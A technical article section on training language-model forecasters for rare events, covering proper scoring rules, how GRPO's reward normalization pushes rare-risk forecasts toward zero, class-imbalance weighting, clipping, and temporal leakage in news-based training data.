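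Ordinary training also made calibration worse on unfamiliar material. Isha Puri says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that "the models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time." On six other question sets, the average ECE was 0.40 for the untrained model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. An error of 21 percentage points is still large, and an advisor on catastrophes will often face questions unlike those it trained on.

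### The same questions with five rewards

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied scoring rules directly to forecasts of events. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and tested it on 965 others. One question was whether the March 2026 report would show a yearly rise of at least 4% in US consumer prices. They gave the model only news from before a cutoff date, and it forecast events 7 to 90 days ahead.

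Turtel and colleagues used a version of GRPO that compares eight answers to each question and omits the usual division by the spread of their rewards. They ran the training five times, changing only the reward. Three of the rewards were the log score, the negative of the Brier score, and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the predicted probability of the event. The other two belong to a family of scores that can emphasize a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasizes fairly low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%.

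Each model answered every test question five times, and the table pools all the answers. AUC, which measures discrimination, is the chance that a question that resolved "yes" received a higher probability than one that resolved "no". Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
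| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

For comparison, a forecaster who always gave 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved "yes", would have a Brier score of 0.204. All five rewards improved the model on every measure. Four of them led to similar Brier scores, but calibration varied more. The model trained with Beta(8,8) was only slightly better calibrated than the untrained model.

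Only the models trained with the log and Brier rewards scored best on the measure they were trained on. On the Beta(8,8) score, the Brier-trained model came first of the five trained models, and the model trained with Beta(8,8) came last. So a developer cannot assume that training on a particular score is the best way to improve it.

### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also estimated where the improvements came from, using a statistical model that their co-author Ville Satopää and others published in 2021. It divides a forecaster's errors into three parts. *Bias* is a general tendency to give probabilities too high or too low. *Information* is the part of the variation in forecasts that follows what will happen, and *noise* is the part that does not. The table shows how much each part reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. A negative number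 means the part got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log and Brier rewards each reduced the score by about 10%, but in different ways. The Brier-trained model made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained model gave steadier answers.

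Noise matters a great deal to someone who acts on a single warning. If an advisor gives a probability of 0.3% on one run and 0.8% on the next, a city that orders emergency supplies when the risk reaches 0.5% is leaving the decision to luck. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.165 to 0.161, and the log-trained model's to 0.163. A developer who can collect several answers to each question may prefer a noisier model if its answers contain more information.

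Reduced bias was the largest source of improvement for every reward, though only barely for Beta(8,8). The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Most of the gain probably came from learning that possible events discussed in the news usually do not happen.

Some of the differences between rewards may be due to chance. A training run depends on a *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices, and the five-way comparison used one seed per reward. Turtel and colleagues repeated only the log and Brier runs, with three seeds each. The Brier scores ranged from 0.164 to 0.167 for the log reward and from 0.164 to 0.168 for the Brier reward. Both ranges are much wider than the gap of 0.0005 in the main comparison. On average, the log-trained models had slightly better Brier scores and were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of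 the three was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model. The contrast between information and noise persisted in the repeated runs.

Nobody has checked the spherical and beta results in this way, and they look fragile. When Turtel and colleagues scored one answer per question instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model had the best Brier score and calibration.

### How the beta family weights probabilities and stays proper

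The beta family helps explain how training with rules that have the same ideal answer can produce different habits. Like the Brier score, it can be understood by imagining many people with different warning thresholds. A person with threshold c loses c from a false alarm and 1 − c from a miss. Reporting the true probability minimizes each person's expected loss, so a score can give some thresholds more weight than others without giving the forecaster a reason to lie.

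If w(c) is the weight on threshold c and r is the stated probability, the score is

−∫ᵣ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if the event happens,
−∫₀ʳ c w(c) dc if it does not.

When the true probability is p, raising r changes the expected score at the rate

p(1 − r)w(r) − (1 − p)r w(r) = (p − r)w(r).

This is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score peaks at r = p for any positive weights. The weights affect only how steeply the score falls on either side. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that practically every proper score for yes-or-no events can be written in this form, a result due to Schervish in 1989.

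Buja, Stuetzle and Shen introduced the beta family in 2005. Its weights are

w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Setting α and β to 1 gives every threshold equal weight and produces half the Brier score. The log score is the limiting case as both approach zero, leaving aside the constant. Its weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without bound near 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine forecasts, sets out. The weight of Beta(8,8) is concentrated around 50%, and that of Beta(2,8) is greatest at 12.5%.

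Perfect training would lead to the same peak under every rule. Real training takes a limited number of steps (200 in this experiment), and each depends on how far apart the rewards of the eight sampled answers are. Suppose one answer says 1% and another says 10%. The formulas give these differences in reward:

| Reward | Advantage of 1% if the event does not happen | Advantage of 10% if it does |
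|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.095 | 2.30 |
| Brier | 0.0099 | 0.17 |
| Spherical | 0.0061 | 0.10 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.014 | 0.21 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |

Beta(8,8) gives nearly the same reward for forecasts of 1% and 10%, but its reward for choosing correctly between 40% and 60% is 0.29, compared with 0.20 for Brier. This would explain the model's poor calibration on a test where most answers were "no". But Turtel and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the models also came to reason at different lengths, with the Beta(8,8) model writing about 2,700 tokens per answer and the spherical one about 360.

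Beta(2,8) puts little emphasis on very small probabilities, because its weight, 72c(1 − c)⁷, shrinks to zero as c does. Below a threshold of about 1.5% it gives less weight than an equal weighting would, and at 0.1% only a fourteenth as much. A Beta weighting emphasizes very small probabilities only if α is below 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the weight is proportional to 1/√c, which grows as c approaches zero. The worst penalty still stays finite, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) shows for all positive α and β. When the true risk is 1%, this score would need roughly 1,400 questions to tell an advisor who says 1% from one who says 0.1%, compared with 1,100 for the log score and 2,000 for the Brier score. None of the five rewards in the experiment was of this kind. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes similarly uneven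 weights for medical risk models, chosen to reflect what is known about the consequences of each mistake.

### Counting a miss a hundred times

A developer who worries about missed catastrophes may try something simpler and multiply the penalty by 100 whenever the event happens. This weights outcomes instead of thresholds, and it makes the score improper. With a weight of w on misses, the expected Brier penalty for stating r is

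wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Setting its derivative to zero gives wp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, so the best report is

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

For a 1% risk and a weight of 100, the formula gives a report of 1/1.99, or about 50%. It is the yes-or-no case of the general result that Lerch and colleagues use to explain why judging forecasters only on disasters favors exaggeration. Weighting the log score the same way leads to the same reports.

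| True risk | Best report when misses count 100 times |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 91.7% |

Suppose the city with the 0.5% threshold consults an advisor trained this way. When the true risk is about 1 in 20,000, the advisor will report 0.5%, and the city will spend $1 million on supplies for an average benefit of about $10,000. This is another case of counting the harm twice. It is also the clearest way a reward can cause alarmism, because even a model that learned its reward perfectly, with no bad luck or shortage of data, would exaggerate by exactly this amount.

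Developers can make the same mistake without touching the reward, by adding extra copies of rare events to the training data or discarding ordinary cases. If 1% of cases are events, balancing the two groups gives each event 99 times the weight of a non-event. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tried three ways of balancing data on ovarian tumors. In their training set, 518 of 2,695 tumors were malignant, so balancing gave the malignant ones 4.2 times their natural weight. The formula predicts that a model trained on the balanced data will overstate the odds of cancer by a factor of 4.2. On new patients, the balanced versions of the standard model overstated them by a factor of about 3.7 to 4.5. Discrimination hardly changed. The balanced models caught more cancers at a fixed threshold of 50%, but lowering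 the original model's threshold had much the same effect.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing the data did not improve discrimination, and it raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

Someone who knows the weight can, in principle, undo the exaggeration by dividing the stated odds by it. But Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and others in which standard corrections did not fully repair models trained on balanced data. An LLM also explains its forecasts, so if the number were corrected from 50% to 1%, the user would still have an explanation written to justify 50%.

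### What the experiment can show about rare events

About 27% of Turtel and colleagues' training questions resolved "yes", so "yes" outcomes were common. Their ECE also uses only ten bins, which hides errors in small probabilities. The log-trained model's low ECE is therefore good evidence that it is calibrated on everyday news questions, but weak evidence that it can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Turtel and colleagues caution that results may change with the base rate, especially for Beta(2,8). The experiment provides good evidence that the choice of reward matters, but it doesn't show which reward is best for warnings of catastrophe.

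To avoid infinite penalties, Turtel and colleagues *clipped* every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. This limited the worst possible log score to about −6.9, but it also meant that the model could not learn from its score how far below 0.001 a risk was.

Consider an event with a true risk of one in 100,000, or 0.001%. After clipping, forecasts of 0.001% and zero both count as 0.1%. All three forecasts earn the same reward whether or not the event happens, so the model loses no reward by overstating the risk a hundredfold or ruling it out. If all eight answers to a question fall below 0.1%, none scores above the group's average, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If the developer also clips the number shown to users, they will see 0.1%, a hundred times the true risk.

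A slightly different precaution pushes the model toward understating risk. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze a log score that applies the 0.001 (0.1%) floor only to the probability of what actually happened. A model that gives an event zero probability receives the full reward of 0 when the event does not happen and −6.9 when it does. A model that honestly says 0.001% also receives −6.9 when the event happens, but slightly less than the full reward when it does not. Saying zero therefore never scores worse, and Ye and colleagues prove that it has the better expected score for any risk below the floor. The problem extends above the floor, up to a true risk of about 0.27%. At a true risk of 0.2%, for example, the expected score is −0.0138 for saying zero and −0.0144 for telling the truth.

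Ye and colleagues used the Brier score for their main training runs, and it needs no floor. But it barely penalizes errors of this size. When the true risk is one in 100,000, answering 0.1% adds only about 0.000001 to the average penalty.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of forecasting questions for training and evaluating LLMs, uses the same floor of 0.001 when it computes log scores for testing, so those scores cannot show whether a model has learned to forecast zero. Raghu and colleagues clip at one in a million, which would make a forecast of one in 100,000 distinguishable from both 0.1% and zero. The worst possible score for a miss would then be −13.8. But a lower floor does not add any events to learn from. If all 7,076 training questions had carried a risk of one in 100,000, there would have been a 93% chance that every one resolved "no".

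## A step in reinforcement learning that pushes rare-event forecasts toward zero

A model can learn to understate rare risks even when its developer chooses a proper score and leaves the outcomes unweighted. This happens because GRPO, in its standard form, rescales the scores separately for each question. The rescaling removes the large penalty for a miss, which a proper score depends on. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this form of GRPO as the typical choice for training models to state their confidence.

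### How GRPO turns scores into adjustments

Suppose the true risk of an event is 5%, and a model answers the question four times, with 3%, 4%, 6% and 7%. After the outcome, a program gives each answer a reward, here the negative of the Brier score. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the four answers, so better-than-average answers come out positive and the others negative. It then divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards. The result is called the answer's *advantage*:

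advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The table shows this example with and without the division, calculated directly from the formulas. The averages assume that the event happens 5% of the time.

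| Forecast | Mean subtracted: no event | Mean subtracted: event | Average | Also divided: no event | Also divided: event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.00185 | −0.03815 | −0.00015 | 1.16 | −1.27 | 1.04 |
| 4% | 0.00115 | −0.01885 | 0.00015 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| 6% | −0.00085 | 0.01915 | 0.00015 | −0.54 | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| 7% | −0.00215 | 0.03785 | −0.00015 | −1.35 | 1.26 | −1.22 |

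Without the division, the averages favor 4% and 6%, the two forecasts nearest the truth, but the division gives the lowest forecast the largest boost and the highest forecast the largest penalty.

When the event happens, the four rewards are about 19 times as spread out as when it does not, so one event can balance 19 non-events. The division rescales both spreads to the same size, so each question pushes forecasts up or down by roughly the same amount. At a 5% risk, 19 out of 20 questions push them down.

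GRPO was developed for mathematics, where the division does less harm. Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on chance, so dividing by a positive number changes how much a problem counts but not which answers to it score best. A forecasting question can turn out either way, and the divisor differs between outcomes, so the division can change which forecast scores best on average.

### Simulated questions and gene experiments

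Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested GRPO on simulated questions whose true probabilities they knew. They divided 10,000 questions into 20 categories, picked a random probability for each category, and used it to draw a yes-or-no outcome for each question. In place of a language model, they used a toy model that learned only which of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, to give for each category. The reward was the log score.

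GRPO pushed forecasts to 1%, the lowest available answer, for every category with a true probability below 50%, and to 99% for every category above 50%. The same algorithm without the division was almost perfectly calibrated. Changing how many updates the algorithm made per batch and how tightly it limited them made almost no difference.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on results from real laboratory experiments. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. The model had to estimate the chance that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

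Bereket and Leskovec also tried two RL methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward, and compares the actual reward with that prediction.

| Method | ECE, simulated | AUC, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | ECE, genes | AUC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
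|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

The gene result probably overstates the problem a careful developer would have. The GRPO model's score on validation questions began falling early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training it for as long as the others to see where it would end up. They also chose equal numbers of strong and weak effects, although strong ones are naturally rare. The fault therefore appeared at a base rate of 50%, where a general pull toward zero would be hardest to see.

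### Where a true 5% ends up

Ye and colleagues derive what the division does to the forecast that the model has an incentive to give. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, given the evidence the model has. Let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's various answers would get if k happened. For large groups of answers, GRPO pulls the model toward

q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j) / (σ(j) + ε)]

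instead of toward q(k). The two are equal only if σ is the same for every outcome. If GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide, the pull is toward q(k) for groups of any size. It is merely weaker by a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers.

For a rare yes-or-no event, the two values of σ are very different. The following is a direct calculation from the formula, not a published result. Suppose the model's answers cluster closely around the true probability q, with a small standard deviation s. The standard deviation of the scores is then about s times the slope of the score at q:

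| Score | σ₁, if the event happens | σ₀, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2(1 − q)s | 2qs |
| Log | s/q | s/(1 − q) |

Under both scores, σ₁ is (1 − q)/q times σ₀. Leaving out ε, which is normally negligible, the target for the event becomes

q̃ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)
= q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

A beta score would not help. Its slopes at q are (1 − q)w(q) and −q w(q), so the weight w cancels out of their ratio.

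The division squares the odds. A 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 361, or about 0.3%.

| True risk | Target after the division |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The city that orders emergency supplies when the risk reaches 0.5% should certainly order them when it is 5%, since ordering then gains $9 million on average. If its advisor reports 0.28% instead, the city will not order them.

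The process does not stop at 0.28% either, because the target depends on the model's current answers. If they cluster around some other value m, the same calculation gives

target odds = true odds × odds of m.

When a model starts at 50%, where the odds are 1, training pushes it toward exactly 5%. Once it reaches 5%, the target drops to 0.28%, and when its answers have fallen to 1%, the target is 0.05%. For any event with a true probability below 50%, the target is always lower than the current answer, so the answers keep falling until they reach the lowest one the model can give. For events above 50%, they rise to the highest in the same way. The toy model's answers followed this pattern in every category.

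Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback numerically, for an event with a true probability of 70%. While the model's answers were spread evenly, GRPO's advantages were nearly correct. Once the answers clustered around 70%, the advantages were biased toward higher answers, and the bias grew as the answers became more extreme. The pattern was similar for the log and Brier scores.

Once all of a model's answers to a question are 0%, its forecasts may also stay there even if the developer then removes the division, because the answers all earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

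These formulas apply to large groups with tightly clustered answers. Real groups often have 4 to 16 answers, so the pull will be noisier, but in the four-answer example it is in the same direction.

### The effect on news and market questions

Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, as part of their work on training a forecaster at several dates before each event. They compared two pairs of training runs, one rewarded with the Brier score and the other with the log score. The runs within each pair differed only in the division. The test covered 230 events from spring 2026, most with more than two possible outcomes. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

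| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Log score with division | Log score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 (lower is better), so training with the division seems to have been worse than no training.

Unusable answers account for some of the gap in the first row. The Brier-rewarded model trained with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the model trained without it, and each received the worst possible score. But the gap remained statistically significant when Ye and colleagues compared only questions on which both models gave usable answers. Both log-rewarded models rarely gave unusable answers. The significance tests cover variation between test questions but not between repeated training runs, so the exact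 size of the effect is uncertain.

The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly in either pair. The division mainly hurt calibration, and the models trained with it were too sure of their forecasts.

In an earlier experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the forecasts with standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance, after reasoning that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero". An advisor on rare disasters should nearly always give forecasts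 in the lowest tenth, so a large share of extreme forecasts isn't an error in itself, but the exact zeros are harder to defend.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the problem

A yes-or-no forecast counts as accurate if it is on the right side of 50%, so a forecast that falls from 5% to 0.28%, or to zero, scores the same. In the simulated experiment, all four methods reached 75% accuracy, which is about the most anyone could achieve when the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer who monitored accuracy, as is natural in mathematics, would have seen nothing wrong with GRPO. Finley's percentage correct has the same flaw, because a forecaster gets no credit for recognizing when an unlikely event is more likely than usual.

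AUC is only a partial safeguard because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, and squaring the odds of every forecast leaves that order unchanged. AUC fell in the simulation because the forecasts had piled up at 1% and 99%, so the model could no longer rank a category with a 3% chance below one with a 40% chance.

ECE also changes little when small probabilities are wrong. A simple check is to add up the forecasts and compare the total with the number of events that occurred. In 1,000 independent questions with a true risk of 5%, about 50 events should happen, but forecasts of 0.28% add up to fewer than three.

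### Questions with several outcomes

Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, the division can make a model overconfident, flatten its forecast, or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on σ. It makes the model overconfident whenever more likely outcomes have smaller values of σ.

In a constructed example, an outbreak has a 48% chance of being small, a 48% chance of being medium and a 4% chance of being severe. The reward is the log score. Across the model's answers, the probabilities for small and medium outbreaks vary by about a tenth of their value. The probability for a severe outbreak varies by only a fiftieth, perhaps because the answers all rely on the same historical rate. The three values of σ are then about 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02, and the target for a severe outbreak rises from 4% to 17%. An advisor trained this way could become alarmist about severe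 outbreaks only because its answers agreed about them.

### Taking the division out

Raising the reward for rare events does not fix the problem. All the answers in a group face the same outcome, so multiplying their rewards by 100 whenever the event happens also multiplies their standard deviation by 100. The advantages stay the same, apart from the effect of ε. The developer in the previous section who counted each miss 100 times would therefore see almost no effect.

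*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem. The model was meant to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a target set by the user. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost more points at higher targets, with a loss of 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. With the division, the model declined about equally often at every target. With the full method, which omits the division, it declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%.

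The direct fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO and PPO also avoid the problem, and in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments all three were about equally well calibrated. Other researchers had already dropped the division for other reasons. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Liu and colleagues removed it in their variant, Dr. GRPO, because it biases training by question difficulty. Turtel and colleagues left it out of the five-rule experiment to keep each score on its original scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division improved a small model's score for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average.

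However, He and colleagues cite studies which found that the division can make training more stable and help the model learn more from each example. Without it, unusually large errors have more influence. The Polymarket model trained without it sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish, and its developers added penalties for such output. He and colleagues had to shrink the rewards at high targets, where the penalty for a wrong answer grew so large that it destabilized training.

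The alternatives can fail too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a model to predict whether an AI agent would complete online shopping tasks. PPO with a newly created critic failed in both attempts because the model never learned to state its confidence in a readable format. RLOO worked well in the same test.

A correct incentive for an advisor on rare events makes training somewhat unstable, because the rare large adjustments have to outweigh the many small ones. A developer can steady the training in other ways, such as by using larger batches of questions or a lower learning rate, which shrink all the adjustments alike.

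## Supply-chain disruptions: learning from events that have already resolved

Even with a proper score and a sound algorithm, a developer needs outcomes to train on, and forecasts of next year's epidemics can't be scored until next year. Developers usually avoid this wait by using past events. They pick an earlier date, hide everything published after it, ask the model for a forecast and score it against what happened next. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) tried this on an event that is uncommon but not very rare in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*.

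### Forecasting shocks from the news

The study uses a monthly index of supply disruptions that economists built from detailed trade records. It covers 25 countries and 88 types of product. A "shock" is a month in which an index rises by at least one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes. For example, the furniture index was 0.53 in October 2025, and a rise of more than 0.35 in November would count as a shock. Shocks followed 14.9% of the 4,972 training forecasts, dated January 2022 to September 2025, and 10.4% of the 452 test forecasts, dated October 2025 to January 2026.

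The model, GPT-OSS-120B, received the latest index values and recent news about the country or product, and estimated the probability of a shock in the following month. Its training reward was the log score. The table compares the trained model with the same model before training, with GPT-5 (OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025), and with a baseline that always predicts the rate of shocks in the training data. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

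| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Shocks among its 46 highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 4 |
| Untrained model | 0.143 | 0.174 | 6 |
| 14.9% every time | 0.095 | 0.045 | – |

GPT-5 and the untrained model did worse than the constant forecaster, and even worse than someone who always said 0%, whose Brier score and ECE would both have been 0.104. Understating risks could not have produced an ECE above 0.104, so both models must have overstated many of them.

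Training cut the ECE from 0.174 to 0.053, but a constant forecaster does slightly better, at 0.045. Turtel and colleagues don't report this figure, which is the gap between the constant forecast of 14.9% and the actual shock rate of 10.4%. The trained model's advantage is discrimination. Of its 46 highest forecasts, 16 came before a shock, whereas about five would be expected among 46 chosen at random.

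The test is fairly small. All 47 shocks fell within four months, and a new tariff or a port strike can hit many products at once, so these shocks are weaker evidence than 47 independent ones would be. It is also unclear how much the model learned from the news, because none of the baselines forecasts from the index's past values. In a published example about waste products, the trained model calculated a 35% chance of a shock if the previous month's rise continued, and 16% if monthly changes were centered on zero. It assessed the news as mixed and gave a final forecast of 30%.

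### Hiding the future

The method comes from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same company, Lightning Rod Labs. It uses two models. The *predictor*, the model being trained, is given only articles published before the cutoff date. The *resolver*, a separate model that does not change, reads later articles and records whether the event happened. The resolver is never shown the forecasts, so the predictor cannot get a higher reward by producing persuasive arguments.

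The predictor, an open-weight model called Qwen3-32B, made four forecasts for each of 5,120 questions. Training compared the log scores of the four forecasts, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the expected calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model seven times as large, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

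*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale. The researchers had an AI model write three questions about each of about 248,000 news articles, and kept 52,183 of the questions. Most ask for a name or a place, such as who will become a country's next prime minister. Their model, OpenForecaster8B, gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct answer given with low confidence earns little. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut this to about 4%, and reporting its true confidence still earned the model the most reward on average. On 302 later questions, the finished model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size.

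An advisor that issues warnings would also need to train on questions about whether an event will happen. Asking who will become prime minister teaches a model little about this, because the question assumes that someone will. Training only on questions like that one did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, and Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training set.

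### How the answer leaks

More than 40% of the questions that the AI model wrote and selected contained their own answers, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, but training improved it once Chandak and colleagues had removed the leaked answers. They suspect that the forecaster trained on unfiltered questions had learned shortcuts that are useless when the answer is not in the question.

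News searches also leak later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) searched for pages on about 390 resolved questions, with date filters set to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. For 41% and 55%, respectively, at least one page revealed the answer.

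Some pages had changed since their listed date. Others were old articles with new headlines in the margin. A 2016 article about missiles, for example, linked to a report of a North Korean launch in December 2023. A page can also give away an answer by omission. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that mentions no war shows that there was no war by 2024. On 93 questions with at least one page that gave away the answer, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the leaky ones. A developer who missed the leaks would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy.

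The order of search results can also reveal information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. An advisor trained on such results could learn to rely on hints of an epidemic that were not available at the time.

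The safest remedy is an archive that no longer changes. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of the news, ending a month before each question resolved. Developers who need live search can add checks against leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines date filters with an AI model that looks for leaks, data tools that stop at the cutoff, and a block on the sites that publish the answers. Such checks help but don't catch everything. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed a filter, and 137 of them (1.37%) still revealed later facts. If leaks are spread evenly, a forecaster who reads 50 such results has about an even chance of seeing at least one.

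For rare disasters, the choice of questions can do more harm than any web page. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, because a no can't be known until 2036. A training set of long-range disaster questions that resolved before their deadlines contains only disasters, so it would teach alarmism, just as judging forecasters only after disasters does. Paleka and colleagues advise keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by now. The supply-chain study meets this standard because its index has a value every month, whether or not anything went wrong.

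A model may also remember the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues require every training event to resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training text ends. But Paleka and colleagues warn that stated cutoffs are unreliable and that only a model's release date is a safe limit. Qwen3 was released in April 2025, after the dates of all the training forecasts. Memory probably had little effect here, though, because the untrained model scored about as badly as someone who always says 50%.

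The supply-chain study's training cases start in 2022, so its model is more likely to have already known some outcomes than the one trained by El Lahib and colleagues, who used only questions from 2025 to be sure they came after GPT-OSS-120B's cutoff. A model that remembers Russia's invasion of Ukraine could be rewarded for recalling its effects on trade, and would learn less about forecasting. Such recall would not have inflated the test results, because the test months came after the model's release.

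### One outcome, several forecasts

A developer with few events can still get more tasks from them by asking about each one more than once. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 tasks by having the model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. On each date, the model searched an archive of news published before then and gave new probabilities. They scored all the forecasts for an event against the same outcome.

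Forecasts made at different times can all be scored fairly against a single outcome, because a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the probability that the evidence supported at the time. If an epidemic began in April, the right forecast may have been 2% in January and 30% in March.

To measure the benefit, Ye and colleagues trained a second model on the same events with only one date for each. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, the untrained model scored 0.731, the single-date model 0.668 and the multi-date model 0.626. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, which are the most useful ones for a warning:

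| Time before the event resolved | Brier gain from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

On another set of questions, FutureX, the overall gain was only 0.012.

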